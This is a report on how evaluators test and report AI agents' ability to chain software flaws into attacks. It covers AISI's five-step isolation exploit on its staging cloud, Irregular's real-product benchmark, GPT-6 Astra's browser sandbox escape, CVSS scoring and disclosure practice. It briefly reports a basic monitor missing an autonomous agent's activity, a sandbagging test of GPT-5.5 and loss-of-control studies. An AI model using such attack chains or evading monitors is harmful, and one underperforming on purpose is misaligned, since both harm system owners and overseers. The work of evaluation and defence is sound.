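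One reproducible success is enough evidence for the system's owner, even if an expert guided the agent at every step. The evaluators also need to know how many attempts failed and how much help the agent had.

Evaluators sometimes find real flaws without looking for them. Irregular built a system to test how models behave in adversarial settings, and reported in December 2025 that the system had started finding real bugs, including three previously unknown flaws in Soft Serve and QuickJS. The developers of both programs have since fixed them.

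### AISI's attack on its own cloud platform

AISI has also tested its own research platform, so it was both the evaluator and the owner. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for configuration errors in the platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service.

The agents attacked only a staging copy of the platform, which had the same defenses and monitoring but no real data, so they couldn't disrupt researchers' work. Their findings applied equally to the real platform. AISI writes at one point of flaws in its "live systems", which could be misread to mean that the agents attacked the real platform.

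AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's command-line access to a virtual machine. From there, the agent had to gain extra permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal login credentials. Like The Last Ones, the exercise did not require the agent to break in first.

AISI tried three methods. In source-code analysis, a commercial coding agent read the platform's code as a security reviewer would. In automated probing, an agent acted on its own in the staging copy and tried to read information that a researcher shouldn't be able to see. In human-guided testing, a security researcher worked with the model, approved each action before it ran, and followed up the most promising leads by hand.

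Source-code analysis took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports that the model rated "high" or "critical". An engineer who knew the code found that many of the problems were less serious than their ratings, or that nobody could exploit them in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and protections elsewhere in the code already dealt with others. AISI sometimes had a second model filter the reports, but its most experienced engineers still had to sort the important ones from the rest, so this method took the most staff time.

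Automated probing and human-guided testing both found a serious error in how the platform kept its users apart. By chaining five steps, an ordinary user could get into other users' workloads and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens, and all the tokens used in the project cost under £1,000. Neither figure includes staff time.

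The methods differed in their harnesses and in how much people helped, as well as in whether the agent could run commands on the system, so the exercise doesn't quite show that an agent has to run commands to find a chain like this. A cleaner test would give the same model the source code in both conditions and let it run commands in only one. AISI also doesn't name the models or report how many runs missed the chain, so the result is a lower bound without a success rate.

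AISI describes two monitoring systems on the staging copy, a basic commercial one that flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event and a more advanced one that flagged some of the aggressive behavior, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials. AISI doesn't report whether any of these alerts came from the five-step chain or how quickly they arrived, so a quieter agent might have gone unnoticed. The owner can still address the gap in the basic system without waiting for a better estimate of the model's ability.

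AISI has fixed the error. Removing any one step generally stops a five-step attack, but the techniques behind the other four steps may still work in a different attack. After a repair, the owner should rerun the chain and let the agent look for a way around the fix. Repairs can easily be incomplete. During work on *CyberGym*, a benchmark of 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects, researchers found 18 incomplete fixes and 34 previously unknown flaws.

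An evaluator could also turn the chain into a new test by building a cyber range with similar cloud permissions and seeing where other models get stuck. AISI compares the skills involved in the chain to those it tests on its own cyber ranges.

### Real products with no planted flaws

Most evaluators who test real systems work with products that belong to someone else. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of real systems, including phones, routers and databases, with their normal defenses in place where possible. Each challenge has fixed product settings and fixed starting access for the agent. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden value that becomes available only when it achieves the goal.

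Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the benchmark. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%), so Astra solved at least 52 that Sol didn't.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels below "elite" don't seem to predict much. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on hard than on easy ones. Irregular has to estimate difficulty before anyone knows a solution, and it warns that a single estimate can be wrong. So the overall gain is more informative than Astra's 39% solve rate on "hard" challenges.

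Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation but doesn't state who commissioned or paid for it. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes the company as a trusted partner to OpenAI and Anthropic, which use its tests. Readers should know about this relationship, especially while the details outsiders need to check the findings remain secret.

Astra found several previously unknown flaws during these challenges. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Irregular reproduced it in several versions, including the latest at the time. Another, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

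An agent can also fail a challenge and still reveal a flaw. Irregular puts an app with a unique name on a test phone, where the browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed. If an agent with access only through the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably got past a barrier that should have stopped it. The phone's maker then probably has something to fix, even though the agent hasn't solved the challenge.

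### The missing link in a browser attack

Astra also found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, and used it to run its own code. However, Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which normally keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. With ordinary settings, an attacker would also need a way to escape the sandbox. Irregular states this clearly, but a summary such as "AI hacks browser" would wrongly suggest that the test had shown a complete attack.

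A report needs to name the missing step because readers can't infer its difficulty from the steps that worked. Suppose an agent can exploit the engine 80% of the time. If it can escape the sandbox half the time after that, the complete attack works 40% of the time, and if it can never escape, the complete attack never works. A test with the sandbox off gives the same result in both cases. The finding therefore supports only the claim that Astra can run code inside this browser's engine with the sandbox disabled.

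It isn't evidence that Astra can't escape a sandbox, either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a separate expert-led assessment in which the model built a complete attack on a hardened browser. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

That assessment also had a gap at first. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but investigators then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Without that second test, the result would have been open to the same objection as Irregular's.

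### How severe is a chain of weak flaws?

System owners who receive many reports often decide what to fix first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. CVSS was designed for individual flaws, so two flaws can each get a modest score even when they form a serious chain.

FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for CVSS version 3.1 explains how to score a chain, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) keeps the same approach. The analyst lists each flaw with its own score, then gives the chain a score that combines the easiest way in with the greatest impact.

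In FIRST's example, an attacker can do serious damage with flaw A but must already have an ordinary account on the computer. Flaw B lets a remote attacker without an account run code there if a user takes an action that helps the attack, but the damage is limited. Using B first gives the attacker the access that A requires.

| | Ease of exploitation | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | 1.8 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
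| Flaw B | 2.8 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| B, then A | 2.8 | 5.9 | 8.8 |

FIRST gives the score for A, and the other numbers follow from the version 3.1 formula. For flaws like these, the formula adds the two parts and rounds the total up to one decimal place. For the chain, 2.84 + 5.87 = 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. An owner who starts with flaws rated 8 or higher would postpone both A and B, although together they belong near the top of the list.

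Listing the flaws in a chain also makes an inflated rating easier to catch. AISI's engineers had to check many "critical" reports by hand, and a list of flaws gives them something specific to test.

The method can still underestimate a chain's impact, because it uses the greatest impact of any single flaw as the chain's rating. If two flaws each reveal half of an administrator's password, the chain gets a low rating because neither flaw does much harm alone, even though the attacker ends up with the whole password. In such cases, the analyst should score the final outcome directly.

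The score also doesn't measure how often a chain works. A five-step chain that almost always fails can have the same score as a reliable two-step one. FIRST stresses that these scores measure severity and should not be used alone to assess risk, so an evaluator needs to report the success rate separately.

In the 2019 guide, FIRST treats a configuration as unreasonable if someone has deliberately made the product vulnerable, for example by disabling security features. An analyst should therefore score the browser flaw as if the sandbox were on.

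### When the two roles conflict

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maintainers privately and publishes the details only after they have had time to fix it. This protects users, but other researchers can't check the claim until the details are published. Irregular is leaving out technical details of Astra's discoveries because some of the flaws may still be in products people use. Socket reports that OpenAI is withholding product names for the same reason.

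A practical answer is to publish in two stages. Evaluators can immediately report the kind of product, the agent's starting access, the outcome, the number of attempts and any defenses they had turned off, then release the technical details once a fix is available. FIRST notes that an analyst can warn users by naming only the general types of flaw that combine, without necessarily giving attackers new ideas. An independent expert could also check the full evidence in confidence. With the first announcement, the evaluators could publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the text. The hash would show that they hadn't changed their claims later, but not that the claims were right.

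Fixing the flaw stops the chain from working, so evaluators can't use it to test the next model. They can keep a private copy of the unpatched system, isolated from other networks because it is still vulnerable. Irregular includes some older versions of products in FrontierCyber and labels them separately, since exploiting a known flaw is a different task from finding a new one. AISI defines its platform in code, so its engineers could probably rebuild the flawed version after fixing it. Keeping a copy is much harder with an online service that only its operator can run.

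Running the same agent on the repaired system is a useful control. If the agent still succeeds, either the fix is incomplete or there is another route.

A published chain can also contaminate later tests, because models may learn it in training or find it online. OpenAI had this concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too. One of its chains used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is disclosing to the maintainers.

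OpenAI dates its new test June–August 2026 but doesn't say when Astra's training data ends, so readers can't tell whether all 20 flaws became public after that date.

Irregular deals with contamination by dating each version of its benchmark and comparing only models that ran on the same version at the same time. A run in June and another in September aren't comparable, because the solution may have become public in between. But testing two models on the same day may still be unfair if one model's training data described the flaw and the other's didn't.

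It is safest to compare models on a flaw that is still private. Evaluators should tell the maintainers about the flaw immediately, then run every model on a private copy of the system before the flaw is published. They also need the model developers' assurance that nobody will train a model on the logs.

Evaluators may also want to give the chain to another model to see whether it can carry out the attack. As with other hints, success then doesn't show that the model could have found the route by itself. They can vary how much they reveal and report each level separately. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) does this with 25 real systems and 40 flaws that had earned rewards of $10 to $30,485. Its tasks range from finding an unknown flaw to exploiting a specific one. CyberGym mainly asks the agent to reproduce a flaw from a description, so a high score there is not evidence that the agent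 can find flaws unaided.

If evaluators used the chain to improve their harness, that system can no longer serve as a held-out test, even without hints.

Testing with hints can also help decide when to publish. Suppose a weaker model completes AISI's five-step attack in none of 20 runs without hints, in 3 of 20 when told which part of the platform contains the error, and in 16 of 20 when given all five steps. The model can follow the steps but has trouble finding them. Publishing them before a fix would therefore let anyone who can use that model carry out the attack.

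## What should a fair report of a chained capability contain?

A fair report has to describe the test as well as the score. A model that completes an attack in 3 of 20 runs is more worrying if it found the route by itself than if its evaluators told it where to look, but the score is the same in both cases.

The table below is an invented entry for the shop whose two flaws let an agent steal refunds. The last column gives the mistake each item helps readers avoid.

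| Item | Invented entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | This system can steal a refund from this shop without hints. We compared no other models | Treating a demonstration as a ranking |
| Model and harness | Dated model version, high reasoning effort, ReAct loop with compaction | Crediting the model with the harness's work |
| Tools and permissions | Order lookup (read only), refund tool (can move money), command line | Assuming that a read-only agent could do the same |
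| Starting access | An ordinary customer account | Confusing an insider's attack with an outsider's |
| Budget | 40 runs of up to six hours, $120 per run on average | Taking the limit of the test for the limit of the system |
| Human help | None after the start of a run | Crediting the agent with an expert's decisions |
| Elicitation effort | Two people for one week, tuning on a different shop, then a frozen setup | Taking a casual attempt for a serious one |
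| Isolated tests | Refund tool alone: 0 of 20. Refund tool with another customer's order number supplied: 6 of 20 | Crediting the chain with what one step can do |
| Milestones and end-to-end success | 22 of 40 runs found another customer's order number, and 6 of those stole the refund | Reading progress as success, or overlooking it |
| Validity checks | Two people read the logs of all 6 successes and 10 random failures. They found no shortcuts | Counting a shortcut as an ability |
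| Safeguards | Developer's misuse filters off, shop's fraud checks on | Assuming that ordinary users could do the same |

The milestones show where in the chain the agent fails. It found an order number in 55% of runs, but stole the refund in only 27% of those runs (6 of 22). When the evaluators supplied the order number, it stole the refund in 30% of runs. The similar rates suggest that the second stage is hard in itself, and not because the first stage leaves the agent short of budget or context. With so few runs, though, this comparison could miss a difference of 25 percentage points.

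Permissions also determine what counts as cheating. In its advice on cheating in agent tests, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends standard expectations for each benchmark about what agents may and may not do. Without a stated rule, two evaluators could score the same logged action differently.

The row on validity checks should say how the evaluators checked. OpenAI cites an Apollo Research test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. Reporting only the answers would have left out this good reason for caution.

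Starace's GAIA study is a good example of open reporting. He used dated model versions where the undated name could later point to a different model, and warned that he couldn't do this for Gemini's preview version. He listed each departure from his preregistered plan and his patch to the testing software. He also reported that 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, and gave results with the faulty runs counted in different ways, so readers can see how much Opus's gain depends on them.

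### One result, three impressions

The invented agent succeeded in 6 of 40 runs, or 15%. At $120 per run, the 40 runs cost $4,800, or $800 per success. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

| Way of reporting the result | Estimate | Range implied by the 95% interval | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per run | 15% | 6% to 30% | The agent usually fails |
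| At least one success in ten runs | 80% | 44% to 97% | The agent will probably get in |
| Cost per success | $800 | $400 to $2,100 | The attack is cheap |

All three figures come from the same six successes, so a writer can choose the first to reassure readers or the second to alarm them. The ranges are wide because there were only six successes. If a reviewer found that one of them came from a shortcut, the rate would fall to 12.5%, the cost would rise to $960 and the chance of success in ten runs would fall to 74%.

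Which estimate matters most depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the shop closes an account at the first suspicious request and the attacker can't easily open another, the 15% estimate is the best guide. If nobody notices failed attempts, the 80% estimate is closer to the real danger.

The 80% also depends on the runs being independent. Suppose the evaluators had used many shops, and the agent succeeded 30% of the time in half of them and never in the rest. The average would still be 15%, but in ten attempts on a randomly chosen shop, the agent would succeed at least once only 49% of the time. NIST's AI 800-3 proposes generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that can account for such differences between tasks. NIST demonstrates the method on 22 models and three benchmarks, but the benchmarks consist of questions rather than chains of tool calls.

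The $800 is the average cost of finding the chain. About 10% of attackers would still have no success after 14 runs, which cost $1,680. An attacker who has found the chain can repeat it for the price of a few tool calls until the shop notices, so it doesn't make sense to compare the $800 with the value of one $54 refund.

A fair summary would be: "In 40 runs from an ordinary customer account, with no human help and the developer's misuse filters off, the agent stole a refund 6 times (15%, 95% interval 6% to 30%), at about $800 per success. If attempts are independent and the shop doesn't react to failures, ten runs costing $1,200 would have about an 80% chance of at least one success." Leaving out any of these details would change the meaning.

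### Rising scores, zeros and human help

If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, the result is a lower bound. OpenAI cites AISI's cyber range tests, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau at 100 million. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under that harness and budget, not as a ceiling. For the shop, the evaluators could write: "The agent succeeded in 2 of 40 runs with 10 million tokens and 6 of 40 with 100 million. We did not test larger budgets, so this is a lower bound on what it can do."

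If no run succeeds, the evaluators could write: "We found no success in 40 runs with this setup. The true rate in this setup could be as high as 9%, and a different setup might do better." These results would not support the claim that the agent cannot steal refunds, because a true rate of 9% would give an attacker about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

Sometimes even a much larger test wouldn't show whether a model has a capability, because evaluators can't safely make the test realistic. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and autonomous replication. None scored highly on external validity, which is how well findings carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never be able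 to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties, and that this would reflect a limit on the evidence they can gather, not the absence of the capability. Evaluators who report a score of zero should therefore state which realistic conditions they left out for safety.

A report of success with human help should describe the help. For example, it might say, "With a security researcher choosing which tool to examine first, the agent succeeded in 12 of 20 runs. Without help, it succeeded in 6 of 40." The first result shows what the researcher and the agent can do together, but not how much the agent contributed, because the researcher might have succeeded alone. To measure the agent's contribution, evaluators also need to test a group of researchers working without it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes such comparisons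 as human uplift studies, where the baseline might be a person with an internet search.

### What OpenAI, NIST and the EU ask for

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook proposes six kinds of detail for future standards on third-party evaluation: the claim, the content of the evaluation, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. The tested system includes the model, its reasoning setting, tool access, harness and safeguards. The budget includes turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost, as well as the expected cost per success where it applies.

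This list covers most of the invented entry but omits starting access, human help, milestones and isolated tests. An evaluator might mention starting access when describing the tasks, but the list doesn't require it. The other three omissions matter more for chains than for single answers. A report could meet all six requirements and still not show whether the agent needed the chain, or whether a person made the hardest decision in it.

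NIST's main document on the subject, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 still linked to that draft, which suggests NIST hadn't finalized it by then. In August, NIST (2026) released a separate draft, AI 200-2, for comment.

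The three parts of NIST's AI 800-2 draft cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. NIST's announcement gives no specific guidance on chains, such as whether to report milestones or single-step tests. The International Network's own guidance does not cover agent tests or how to interpret results. The Network refers evaluators to the NIST draft and three other documents for agent reliability, harness design and setting up test environments.

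Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on the draft, urged NIST to make reliability an objective alongside accuracy. Reliability matters especially for chains. An agent that always completes the same half of its tasks and one that completes each task half the time both score 50%, but a shop could safely use only the first, and only for the tasks it completes.

The EU's requirements are in Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, which is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models. In a statement published with it, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

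The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; "GPAI" means general-purpose AI) requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code's glossary defines these terms and gives examples of how to show each one.

| Requirement | Meaning | Examples in the glossary |
|---|---|---|
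| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the test itself | Large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, detailed inspection of logs |
| External validity | The result can stand in for behavior outside the test | A description of the environment and how it differs from the real world |
| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results under the same conditions | Independent reproduction, or secure release of data, code and elicitation techniques to the EU's AI Office |

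Appendix 3 also sets a duty on elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes it as using methods that are at least state of the art and that match both what people misusing the model could do and how the company expects others to use the model. Examples include adapting the harness, tools, fine-tuning and computing power.

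These definitions don't mention chains, milestones or human help, though some are broad enough to include them. For example, a description of how the environment differs from the real world should cover starting access. The glossary also suggests varying individual parts of an evaluation, which could include removing a tool, but its examples are the strength of prompts and of safeguards. A company could satisfy the wording without testing any step alone. The Code also allows lighter checks during a model's life that don't have to meet Appendix 3.

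The definition of a "non-state external threat" elsewhere in the Code is a useful model for describing attackers. The European Commission describes this threat as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. An evaluator using this definition could say that such a group could easily afford $800 per success, and that a test starting inside the target's network skips a step the group would have to complete.

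### What published papers leave out

Readers of academic papers often can't find out whether the model had tools. The largest audit of the problem is Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* (2026). They searched for papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. A language model sorted 112,303 records, and 18,574 papers qualified.

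Starace describes the audit as covering 4,766 papers. These are the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could retrieve and read by machine, and they used them to measure what papers disclose. Their main finding comes from 12,668 papers whose models they could place on Epoch AI's capability index, where GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Gringras and Salahshoor found that the best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of the test (this figure is from their results section; the abstract gives 10.85). They describe this gap as almost one model generation and found that it was growing by about 4 points a year.

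The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence, because most papers don't say when their tests took place. When no date was available, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead lowered the median gap from 10.45 points to 3.83. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median was 3.52. Those papers may differ from the rest in other ways, but an evaluator who quotes only the 10.45 figure leaves out the most direct evidence.

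The findings on disclosure don't depend on that assumption:

| What the full text disclosed | Share of relevant papers |
|---|---|
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on, for models that have one | 21.2% |
| Tool use, for models that can use tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

Even so, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor give the composite example of a paper that tests GPT-4o mini on diagnosis, with no reasoning mode or tools, and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. Without a description of the tools, readers can't tell whether a model lacked the ability to diagnose or just lacked a way to look up the patient's test results.

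The audit doesn't show that the papers' conclusions are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor measured distance from the frontier and didn't rerun any of the tests, so a newer model with tools might also fail some of them. They also used a language model to read the papers, although they checked its judgments against 231 papers they had coded themselves. Their proposed checklist, the 13-item VERSIO-AI, covers tools and the harness. But its three grounds for immediate rejection concern the model's identity, the declared frame of the claim and the reasoning mode, so an agent paper could pass that first screen without describing its tools.

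*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf et al., 2026) found a similar trend in medicine. Across 11,628 records, the average time from a model's release to a paper's publication rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. Some of this rise was unavoidable, because the models in early 2023 were too new for long delays.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding that agent papers could report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark without giving enough detail to explain why. The difference could come from the harness, the sampling settings, the choice of tasks or the version of the grader.

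### What to publish and what to withhold

More detail lets outsiders find mistakes, but it can also help someone carry out the attack. A practical test is whether a detail would lower the cost of success for an attacker who already has access to the model. Reporting the number of runs would not lower that cost, but publishing a tuned harness might. If the harness raised other people's success rate from 15% to 60% at the same cost per run, the cost per success would fall from $800 to $200.

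By this test, evaluators can publish most of the invented entry immediately. The rows on tools and milestones need more care, because they reveal which two parts of the shop combine into an attack. Until the shop has fixed the flaws, the evaluators could write "a lookup tool and a payment tool" and leave out the software's name.

Full logs, attack code, the tuned harness and private test tasks can go to reviewers who agree to keep them secret. Even harmless tasks need this protection to prevent contamination. For example, OpenAI says METR and Apollo have had access to its models' reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5. The EU Code similarly offers the option of secure release to the AI Office, and the European Commission says the AI Act's confidentiality protections cover information sent there.

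A reviewer's opinion is more credible if the company can't influence it. The European Commission defines an independent external party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. A reviewer who needs the company's approval to publish may still be right, but readers should know about the arrangement, as METR's readers did with its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

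The reviewer should choose which logs to read. In the invented entry, reading all six successes is easy, and a random sample of the 34 failures is a reasonable compromise. If broken tasks had caused four of the failures, a random ten would include at least one of them about 77% of the time. That figure would not hold if the company chose the ten. Reviewers should therefore state publicly who selected the logs, how many they read, and whether they reran anything. NIST similarly encourages evaluators to share how they reviewed their logs when they report results on agents.

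Readers without access to the secret material can still check whether the counts, rates and costs agree with one another. They can also compare the claim with the starting access and ask which steps the test skipped. If the evaluators run the same system on a public test, such as AgentCyberRange, and publish that result in full, outsiders could reproduce that part of the work. A match would show that the evaluators' methods are sound on the public test, but it wouldn't prove the secret result.

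A report should also give a reason for each omission. OpenAI makes its reporting list subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", but security and confidentiality are different reasons. An unpatched flaw is a security concern that ends once users have installed the fix. A company might want to keep its harness confidential forever, for commercial reasons or because the details are embarrassing. If evaluators state which reason applies and when they will reconsider it, readers can check later whether the missing details have been published.
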